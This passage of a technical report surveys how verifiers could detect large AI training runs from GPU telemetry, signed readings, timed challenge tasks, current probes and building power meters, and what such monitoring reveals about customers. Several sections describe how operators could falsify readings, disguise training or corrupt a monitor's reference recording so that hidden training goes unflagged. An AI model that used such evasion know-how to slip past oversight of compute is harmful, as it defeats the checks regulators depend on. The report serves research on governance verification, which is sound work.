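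The companies, or a central body, would then add up each customer's possible training across all providers. They would count workloads together if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. An inspector would investigate if the total, or the combined operations per second, was too high.

The speed limit is meant to slow evasion, because Seferis and Fist don't think anyone can make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they regard a delay of three years or more as a success because other models would have overtaken the developer's model by then. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years takes about 2,700 H100s running continuously at 40 percent of their peak speed.

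The argument holds only if few companies can host such large runs (Seferis and Fist assume fewer than ten) and those companies know who their customers are and share their records. Seferis and Fist say that this sharing is only partly in place, and they expect politics to be the main obstacle because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. The totals will also be wrong if one customer uses false details to open accounts under several names.

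Seferis and Fist support their case with reasoning and have not tested it on real workloads. Their classification is also very cautious, since it labels any workload that exceeds even one of its three limits as potential training. A large chatbot service could exceed all three. They accept unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But much of the computing at those companies is inference, so those companies' records would be full of workloads labeled as potential training.

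A detector based on telemetry could remove many of these cases, but its errors would add up over time. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 H100s for inference for a year and trains nothing. With the false-positive rate of 3.06 percent from the previous section, the detector would label about 2.7 million GPU-hours as training. Even if the GPUs ran at only 20 percent of their peak speed, the monitor would count 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training that never happened, nearly twice the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban a training run. The monitor would have to measure the false-positive rate for each customer's ordinary work and subtract the expected errors, or count only GPUs that looked like training for hours at a time.

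Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a leading model at separate sites that exchanged almost no data. They note that nobody has shown this to work at the scale of the largest models. They expect regulators may need proof from the hardware itself if someone does.

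## Why should an inspector believe the readings?

Every accuracy figure so far holds only if the readings are genuine. The risk that they are not depends on who handles them between the GPU and the inspector.

### The path of a reading

Each power reading starts at the sensor on the GPU's circuit board. Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the GPU, converts the sensor's output to watts. The driver, part of the server's system software, fetches that figure for NVML. A monitoring program queries NVML once a second and sends the reading over a network to the computer that runs the classifier.

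| Link | Cloud company monitors a tenant | Outside verifier monitors an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | Cloud company | Operator |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA writes it, cloud company installs it | NVIDIA writes it, operator installs it |
| Driver | Usually cloud company | Operator |
| Monitoring program | Cloud company | Operator, unless something protects it |
| Network | Cloud company | Operator, as far as the edge of the site |
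| Classifier | Cloud company | Verifier, if it runs off-site |

A cloud company can largely trust its own readings because it controls nearly every step in producing them and has no reason to deceive itself. The tenant can change what the GPU computes, and so what the sensor measures, but can't change the readings afterwards.

This holds only if the company runs the driver. Some tenants rent a whole server and install their own operating system, and tenants who rent a virtual machine often run the GPU's driver inside it. The company can still read power and temperature through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works regardless of what the tenant installs, but it may lose some other readings. Rahman and Tajdari's cloud scenario doesn't cover these cases.

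The company's confidence also doesn't extend to anyone else. A regulator who gets the readings from the company has to trust the company.

An outside verifier is in a much worse position. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, including the H100.

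### Three protections

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a verifier would need before their results apply to a hostile operator.

The monitoring program has to get its values from somewhere the operator can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari suggest either a sealed-off area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware or a route through firmware that the hardware has checked at startup.

The GPU has to sign the readings with a key held in its hardware, so that the verifier can detect any change made to them on the way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, ideally in a dedicated security module, and shares the public key with the verifier in advance. The chip uses the private key to calculate a signature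 from the readings, and the verifier checks it with the public key. If anyone has changed even one digit, the check fails.

A signature alone doesn't show when the GPU took the readings. An operator could save a week of signed readings from an ordinary chatbot server and send them later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the GPU includes it in what it signs, so old readings will contain the wrong number.

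Signing the readings should add very little overhead. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing each 30-second window once would add about 6 percent to its 1,080 bytes. Signing every second's 36 bytes separately would nearly triple the data.

**The monitoring software needs a verified startup.** Otherwise, the operator could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. In a secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before starting it. Rahman and Tajdari want this protection to cover the monitoring program, the classifier, and the code that calculates the features. The verifier could run the classifier and the feature code on its own computers, which would leave less software to protect, but the raw readings would then have to leave the site.

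Even with all three protections, a verifier still has to worry that someone has tampered with the power sensor, which sits outside the GPU chip. False readings from the sensor could still carry valid signatures, because a signature only shows that a reading wasn't changed after it was signed.

An operator could also leave some GPUs out. Signed readings from 9,000 GPUs don't show what another 1,000 unreported GPUs are doing. O'Gara and colleagues warn about such selective reporting and argue that a verifier needs to know which chips belong to a cluster. The verifier would therefore need a register of chips and a rule for what happens when one of them stops reporting.

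### What can today's GPUs prove?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have some of the necessary parts, because the company sells a feature called confidential computing. This feature prevents a cloud company from seeing the data that tenants process on its GPUs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws on a RAND report to describe how attestation works on the H100. NVIDIA builds secret keys into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature. It can then produce an attestation report, and software in a protected area of the server's main processor verifies that report.

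A valid attestation report is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Security engineers call the contents of such a report "measurements", but in the process that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a typical measurement identifies the device's firmware rather than its power draw or temperature. A verifier could therefore receive a valid report and, a second later, a false power reading from the same server.

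Nothing in these accounts indicates that the H100 signs its telemetry. Monfared and colleagues write that it has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use. They say confidential computing provides "basic telemetry sealing" but doesn't guarantee an account of how much computing the GPU did. O'Gara and colleagues likewise describe signed measurements of computing as something chips could be designed to produce.

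A verifier might avoid this problem by running the driver and the monitoring program inside a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. Attestation would then cover the software at both ends of the connection between processor and GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using similar methods to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Recording telemetry this way seems feasible with existing hardware, though none of these papers tests it.

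Scale has been another obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, which ruled out any large training run. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expected NVLink to need its own. NVIDIA has since advertised confidential computing across several GPUs for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and across a whole rack for Vera Rubin, the one after that. This should let a verifier check many GPUs together, but GPUs that encrypt the traffic between them don't necessarily sign their power readings.

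The main weakness is that NVIDIA designed confidential computing to protect the user of a GPU, whereas a verifier needs protection against the user. The operator has the GPU in its own building and can take it apart. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA explicitly says the feature is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already broken it at low cost. They also list successful attacks on the equivalent features of Intel's and AMD's processors. These protections may be enough for a company that would lose its licence if an inspector found a tampered server, but they are unlikely to stop a state.

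The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which writes the firmware, keeps its source code secret and holds the signing keys. A US regulator may accept that more easily than a Chinese regulator would.

### Adding hardware to the chip

Several proposals would build stronger protection into the hardware. In a report from an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding secure meters to AI chips. A meter could measure clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or data moving through memory and NVLink. The report cites an argument for using clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count, hard to tamper with and a reasonable guide to the number of operations. With several meters, a verifier could check one against another.

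The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its guarantee processor sits between the GPU and everything else, so it can inspect all the data and instructions that go in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips, along with the GPU's memory and other components. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys, and the GPU can no longer sign anything. Some versions would also blow fuses in the GPU to disable it permanently.

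The guarantee processors in different servers could combine their records and certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules by blocking the GPU. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can check it for backdoors.

A verifier who only wants trustworthy telemetry doesn't need all of this. Petrie and Aarne write that an enclosure used for verification needs only to show evidence of tampering. It needs to disable the GPU only if the hardware has to guarantee how the operator will use the GPU in future. But if a guarantee processor had access to every instruction, it could count operations directly, and a classifier that infers training from power and temperature would add little. Signed telemetry is best seen as a cheaper and less intrusive alternative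 that gives weaker evidence about the work but requires fewer changes to the chip.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add a flexHEG:

- **Built into the chip or its circuit board.** This gives the best security, but the manufacturer has to do most of the work, and it can't help with existing GPUs.
- **Fitted to existing GPUs.** The guarantee processor could replace the server's network card or management controller, or use a spare PCIe slot. Such additions are easier to disconnect, so they need a good enclosure.
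- **New firmware.** This is faster, but the company that makes the component has to sign the firmware, and outsiders may struggle to check what it does.
- **Software on the server's main processor.** Outsiders can develop this without the manufacturer, but it is only as secure as the hardware already in place.

### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the forefront of AI development. If a manufacturer started work at the end of 2026, the process would therefore finish 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, to catch the current wave of data-centre construction. Only the firmware, software and retrofitting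 routes could come close to that.

Ansari cites a slightly slower estimate for hardware mechanisms in general, with 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before they are widely used. The two estimates are not independent, because Onni Aarne helped write both sources.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would regard a cost increase as a significant burden at 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required the hardware and 20 percent if it had high-level support. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so if GPUs were the only expense, these limits would be about $300 to $600, $1,600 and $6,300 per GPU. The real limits would be somewhat higher, because a data centre also pays for buildings, networking and power.

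Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (engineering work but no new research), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype) and speculative. The following ratings are the most relevant to telemetry:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Classifying workloads when the operator cooperates | Currently deployable |
| Classifying workloads when the operator tries to evade detection | Near-term |
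| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP with secure meters on the chip | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |

The ratings come from a literature review by one researcher, Ansari, who ran no new tests and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether workload classifiers could withstand deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari's paper from the same year partly fills that gap, but only for readings that the operator can't falsify. The second row of the table therefore depends on the fourth whenever the operator is a state.

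Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, because a company will comply if breaking the protection costs more than obeying the rule. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but it would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving traces. Inspectors could look for those traces, much as nuclear inspectors check their seals. The more serious danger is that a state could interfere with the chips' design or manufacture and weaken the protection on a whole production run.

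### Trusting neither the server nor the GPU

Monfared and colleagues assume that both the server and the GPU may be under hostile control. The verifier sends the GPU a task with a fresh random input, checks the answer and measures how long it took, rather than asking for readings. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer takes longer. These timed tasks need only a network connection, but the verifier can also bring its own sensors, which the next section covers.

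Monfared and colleagues designed four tasks, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the GPU.

**Parallel hashing.** A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, and it can only do so by trial and error. If it makes *R* attempts per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

average time to solve a puzzle = 1 / (*R* × *p*)

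Suppose a puzzle takes 8,000 attempts on average. A GPU that makes 800 attempts per second needs about 10 seconds, or 20 if other work takes up half its capacity. But solving a puzzle depends so much on luck that the time for one puzzle typically varies by as much as the average. Averaging over 20 puzzles, roughly the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, still leaves a typical error of 22 percent (1/√20). In tests on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, running a language model slowed the answers, and a larger model slowed them more.

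In the sequential task, the GPU repeatedly squares a large number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by another large number, about a million times in some tests. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. Running times varied much less than for hashing, so the verifier needs fewer measurements. This task mainly detects work on the GPU's general-purpose circuits.

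The **matrix multiplication** task uses the tensor cores. On an H100, Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed. The verifier can check the result with much less computation by multiplying the matrices by random lists of zeros and ones. Each check misses a wrong result at most half the time, so all five checks miss it at most once in 32. However, the result contains more than a billion numbers, or about 4.3 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Larger language models again caused longer delays.

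**Memory.** The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with incompressible random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a hash that requires the GPU to read this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same GPU, part of the data no longer fitted, and the GPU's responses to the verifier became visibly slower.

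These results show that the method can detect when a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not that it can detect training. The competing work in the tests was language-model inference, and training could cause a delay of the same length. Monfared and colleagues don't report how often the method would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they leave the choice of thresholds to future research. They tested individual GPUs of two models. The verifier has to know which model it is testing, because a faster GPU can do other work and still respond on time. They propose to identify the model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but these differences can't be used to distinguish one H100 from another.

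The overhead is much higher than telemetry's. Monfared and colleagues ran each task for ten minutes alongside a language model that was already in use. The three computing tasks ran continuously, used noticeably more power and took up memory. The hashing and sequential tasks also clearly slowed the language model. In a large training run, such delays could hold up the whole cluster.

The memory task used hardly any extra power and barely slowed the model, because it ran only at random moments up to two minutes apart. But it permanently occupies most of the GPU's memory. The verifier stores 60 gigabytes of random data on an 80-gigabyte H100, which leaves only 20 for the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so it would fit on two H100s without the memory task but need at least seven with it.

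The tasks would slow legitimate work least on GPUs that the operator has declared idle, since those GPUs should have none. A verifier could also use the tasks occasionally to check suspicious telemetry. If the telemetry shows a GPU as idle but the GPU takes twice as long as expected to multiply two matrices, the verifier has a reason to send an inspector.

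## Can sensors outside the chip check the readings?

A verifier who trusts neither the server nor the GPU can still measure the electricity they draw. A sensor on a power cable doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware, the driver or any other software the operator controls. To change what the sensor measures, the operator has to change what the GPU does, which is much harder than changing a number in a report.

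A verifier who relies on a current sensor gets one reading instead of the nine that NVML provides. But if the sensor is close enough to the chip, it can measure current thousands or millions of times a second. A sensor on one GPU's power cable can pick up events that last a few milliseconds. A sensor at the wall socket measures the whole computer, and one at the building's supply measures the total for thousands of GPUs and their cooling.

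### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp tested such a sensor on an H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the GPU's power cable and measured the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Each recording contains about 50 million measurements, while NVML, polled once a second, would provide 45 in the same time.

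The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, reloading the model before every run. The other 250 recordings covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers, and included an idle GPU.

Like Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp used two random forests in sequence. Most of their 30 features describe how strongly the current fluctuates at different frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the signal. The forests correctly classified 97 percent of recordings as training, inference or other work when tested on models they had not learned from.

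The fast measurements are useful mainly because they show the optimizer update, which readings taken once a second rarely catch. During the update, the current is quieter than in the forward and backward passes and has a short, deep dip that doesn't occur during inference.

The method does not need millions of measurements a second. Nearly all of the signal's power was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only about 38,000 measurements a second. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper recording equipment.

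The probe doesn't seem more accurate than NVML for ordinary work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right about 98 percent of the time, although it chose between only two categories and used different workloads. The main reason to use a probe is that the operator can't falsify its readings through software.

The test also left out some important cases. In every inference recording, the model was processing a prompt, not generating a reply. This makes the test harder in one way, because processing a prompt resembles the forward pass of training, but it leaves untested the text generation that keeps a chatbot server busy. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a large training run took 20 seconds per step, most five-second recordings would contain no update.

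In an outside check, Kimpson re-analysed the published recordings using a lower sampling rate and 25 features, and reached a somewhat lower accuracy of 91 percent.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for optimizer updates raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent.

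This kind of probe can't directly check the power that NVML reports, because it doesn't measure voltage or steady current. It responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 Hz. For a direct comparison, a verifier would need a power meter like the one Yang and colleagues wired between the power supply and the card.

### Comparing the work with a declaration

A classifier that recognises training needs examples of training and can fail on kinds of work not included in its examples. In November 2026, Kimpson tested an approach that avoids some of these problems. The operator declares what a GPU will be doing, the verifier records that work, and software later flags anything that looks different from the recording. The verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The method doesn't need to work across GPUs, because the verifier records the same GPU it will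 monitor.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 and measured the current about 200,000 times a second for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work consisted of generating text and processing prompts with a small language model (168 million weights), and sitting idle.

The software is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random until each one is alone. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson built the forest from about 57 minutes of declared work and set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate recording of text generation and idling.

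The test day included 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. With Kimpson's usual alarm rule (three flagged windows out of five), the median delay was 3.0 seconds, which is about as fast as that rule allows. (This excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active.)

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The monitor raised no alarms while the GPU was generating text, which it did for only 28 minutes. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. The test day included no prompt processing, so the false alarm rate for that is unknown.

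An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something the operator didn't declare. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that went through the steps of training but discarded each update. Training and unrelated programs scored about the same, so a higher score doesn't mean that training is more likely.

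Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. Treating alarms this way could work in a data centre that has agreed to run a short list of inference services, but it would work badly for an ordinary cloud company, whose customers change their programs all the time without telling anyone.

### Why the recording has to be complete and clean

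The recording alone determines what the monitor treats as normal work, so the effect of a gap in the recording depends on what is missing. When Kimpson used only text generation to build the forest and set the threshold, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle. So many false alarms would make the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem.

A less obvious mistake did more damage. Kimpson again built the forest only from text generation, but set the threshold using both text generation and idling. The forest gave idling a very high score because it had been built without examples of idling. This raised the threshold so much that training no longer exceeded it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

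An operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the verifier makes the recording. In some of Kimpson's tests, including a small share of training in the recording was enough to make the monitor miss training later, again without false alarms.

A verifier can look for such failures by deliberately running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's known training, and the one with the faulty threshold flagged 0.17 percent. But some corrupted recordings passed this check, because the monitor could detect ordinary training while missing training that looked more like the declared work. The test training therefore has to resemble what the operator might be hiding.

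The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely enough to know that the GPU is doing only the declared work. Inspectors have a similar problem when they verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a reference warhead, because they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

The recording should also cover several days. When Kimpson based the comparison on about four minutes of text generation from a single day, the comparison flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of text generation from other days.

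It isn't clear how well the method would work for a company with dozens of models. The margin was narrow even with one small model, with declared work scoring from 0.39 to 0.68 and other work from 0.66 to 0.71. Each additional model would need its own recordings and could widen the range that counts as normal, which might leave more room for hidden work.

### At the wall socket

Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a consumer smart plug. They did this for 49 runs on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a gaming GPU, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings taken at nearly the same moment. For the 13 runs of ordinary work, including an idle baseline, the best straight line was

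wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

If NVML reports 300 watts, the formula predicts 367 watts at the wall. The formula's constant 76 watts covers the rest of the computer. A slope close to 1 means that when NVML's reading rose by 100 watts, power at the wall rose by about the same amount. Power supplies lose some energy as heat, so the slope should be slightly above 1, not below it. NVML may have slightly overstated the changes, or scatter in the data may have flattened the line.

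The individual readings scattered around the line by about 38 watts, so a verifier who compared the two sources second by second would notice only fairly large falsifications. Averages over several minutes could reveal smaller ones, as long as the rest of the computer drew steady power.

The plug also measures power used outside the GPU, which NVML doesn't cover. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts above NVML's. In some runs that disguised training, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the computer's main processor was working hard. Including all 49 runs raised the slope to 1.50. An unusually large gap could give a verifier a reason to investigate, although legitimate programs can also keep the main processor busy.

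Rahman and Tajdari didn't test whether the plug would expose falsified NVML readings, or how much using both sources would improve a classifier. A data-centre server would be harder to check than a desktop. It typically has eight GPUs, so a meter on its power supply can only confirm their combined power use, and its powerful fans add to the power use that NVML doesn't measure.

### From the building's power supply

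One meter on a data centre's power supply could cover thousands of GPUs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating pattern of a large training run in a data centre's total power. They used a simulated power curve because they had no measurements from a real building.

In the simulation, one large job uses 90 percent of the power that goes to AI, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The software has to classify the large job as training or inference. If it is training, its synchronised steps make the power rise and fall regularly, about once a second.

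The wave's frequency drifts because GPUs overheat, networks get congested and every step waits for the slowest GPU. This drift makes simpler methods miss more training runs. A test that looked for a wave of constant frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59 percent when it typically wandered by 0.1 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for tracking drifting signals from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping sections of 16 seconds. In each section, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one section to the next. Each possible path gets a score:

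score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) / number of sections

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the power at one frequency divided by the median for that section. Each step between neighbouring frequencies, which are 0.0625 cycles a second apart, lowers the path's score by one point. A training run keeps a high score even if its frequency drifts, because the path can follow the drift. Inference fluctuates at many frequencies at once, so no single path stays strong for long.

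The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 such periods, so a data centre without a large training run would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by combining evidence from many periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms in total.

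Most attempts to disguise training made little difference in the simulation. The most effective one hid up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average power over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32 percent, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle largely cancel out. The H100's default power reading would have the same problem, since it is also a one-second average.

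Activities other than training can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of them, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a power controller switching back and forth. Three classifiers labelled at least 97 percent of each kind as training. A verifier could list the harmless rhythms for each building, but would need access to the hardware to do so.

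Some data centres may also install batteries or other energy storage to protect the grid from the power swings of training. Storage large enough to smooth out these swings completely would hide them from a meter at the building's supply. The verifier could then measure the power between the storage and the GPUs, or the power flowing in and out of the storage.

The simulation is more convincing for training than for inference. Its model of training comes from earlier research based on published measurements, and Patel and colleagues saw large, fast power swings in Microsoft's training clusters. Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher. The method also can't measure the size of a training run, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*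 calculated that total power puts only a loose limit on the amount of hidden computing.

Electricity companies' billing records are much too coarse to reveal a one-second rhythm, but they could help a verifier find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this depends on a data centre's size. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The paper cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, but it suggests that inspectors could check each site individually.

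A site with 100 H100s draws only about 0.1 megawatts, so it would be hard to find among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The sites that pose a problem are much larger. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s draws only about 1 megawatt but could complete, in under two weeks, a training run that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban.

A large, steady load doesn't necessarily come from AI. Cryptocurrency mines produce a similar pattern, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run continuously. Inspectors could use the records to choose which sites to visit, but couldn't tell from them whether a site does AI work, let alone trains models. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a state hiding a data centre could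 block.

### What would it take to install the sensors?

The closer a sensor is to the chip, the more sensors a verifier needs. The table assumes 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight.

| Place | Sensors needed | What they could help show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's power cable | 10,000 | What kind of work each GPU is doing | Two studies, each on one H200 |
| Server's power supply | 1,250 | Whether the reported power is roughly right | 49 runs on one desktop computer |
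| Building's supply | One or a few | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulations |

Sensors on individual cables would also produce a lot of data. If each probe took 200,000 measurements a second at 2 bytes each, 10,000 probes would produce 4 gigabytes a second, about 11,000 times as much as NVML readings from the same GPUs. A small computer beside each probe could calculate the features and send only those, but the verifier would have to protect these computers too.

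Both studies used the H200 NVL, a card with its own power cable that a verifier can clamp a sensor around. Many large training clusters use versions of the H100 and H200 that have no separate cable, because they plug into a circuit board shared by eight GPUs and draw their power through it. A verifier would need to build sensors into that board or measure all eight GPUs together, and neither study tested either approach.

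A verifier could save money by checking a random sample of GPUs. Suppose the operator falsifies the NVML readings of 500 out of 10,000 GPUs. If the verifier puts power meters on 100 GPUs chosen at random, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of the 500. However, the operator must not be able to tell which GPUs have meters, and that would be hard to ensure inside the operator's own building.

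The sensors need protection, because an operator with access to the cables could remove a probe or feed it a false signal. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that their meter would show signs of any tampering. Meeting these assumptions requires seals, signed data and regular inspections. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Companies may also object to the probes, because fast current measurements can reveal details of their models.

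All the probe recordings come from one model of GPU, hosted by one company, Amodo Design. Nobody has shown that a classifier built on one H200 works on another, or on a different model. Rahman and Tajdari's success across nine models with NVML gives some reason for optimism, but small differences between circuit boards might matter more at 200,000 measurements per second than at one per second. For comparisons with declared work, the verifier could avoid this problem by making a new recording on every GPU, but a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would then need 10,000 supervised recordings.

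## What does telemetry reveal about the people who use the GPUs?

Rahman and Tajdari describe NVML telemetry as privacy-preserving because it gives no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers). This is an advantage over checks that require an inspector to read the code. But telemetry can still reveal information about users, just as a phone bill shows whom someone called and when without recording the conversations. Even Heim and colleagues, who want cloud companies to use such technical data for regulation, warn that analysing some of it could expose details of a customer's data.

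### What a monitor can see

An idle GPU draws little power, so it is easy to see when a customer is using GPUs and how many. A training detector also shows which of those GPUs are probably training. When a training run starts, memory fills on many GPUs within minutes. If the run crashes, power and memory use drop on all of them at once, and memory fills again when the developer restarts the run. On inference servers, power rises and falls with demand, which gives a rough idea of how popular a service is and which time zones its users live in.

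Memory use also gives a loose upper bound on the size of a model in training. If a developer trains every weight with AdamW and stores each number in 4 bytes, then each weight, its gradient and its two running averages take up 16 bytes. A run that fills 60 gigabytes on each of 64 GPUs uses 3.84 terabytes, which is enough for at most 240 billion weights. The true number is probably much lower, because intermediate results and extra copies of the model also take up memory. Memory use is less informative on inference servers, because they reserve memory in advance.

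A cloud company can link telemetry readings to a customer through its billing records. The readings then show what the customer did with the rented GPUs.

Suppose a start-up rents 2,048 H100s. On 2 March, memory fills on all of them and the detector classifies the workload as training. In the third week the run crashes nine times, then restarts with much less memory in use. The run ends on 13 April, and a week later the start-up expands its inference servers from 200 GPUs to 1,500.

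A competitor with these readings could estimate that six weeks of training took between 1.8 and 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the GPUs ran at 25 to 40 percent of their peak speed. That is enough to train a model with 30 billion weights on 10 to 16 trillion tokens. The crashes suggest that the start-up had to scale something back, and the extra servers suggest that a launch is close. The competitor could bring its own launch forward, or try to hire the start-up's engineers during the bad week. A foreign government with readings from the whole cloud company could follow every customer this way and see which were close to a new model.

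### Can physical signals reveal the model itself?

A side channel is a by-product of computing, such as timing or a magnetic field, that reveals information meant to be secret. Security research on GPU side channels shows how much a determined observer can learn, though usually with much better access than an NVML monitor has.

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) ran a spy program, with only an ordinary user's permissions, on the same GPU as the program they wanted to observe. They could use free memory, the GPU's performance counters and the time that operations took to identify websites, time the keystrokes in a password box and reconstruct the structure of a neural network. Free memory is closely related to NVML's "memory used", so even this harmless-looking reading can reveal what a user is doing if someone takes it often enough to catch each change.

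Three years later, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. Each step of a neural network produced its own pattern in the current, with a sharp drop between steps. For 40 of 64 test networks, they recovered the exact sequence of steps. They also rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from their signals, and the copies performed about as well as the originals when trained on the same data. The signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly on the numbers involved, so it revealed a network's design but not its weights.

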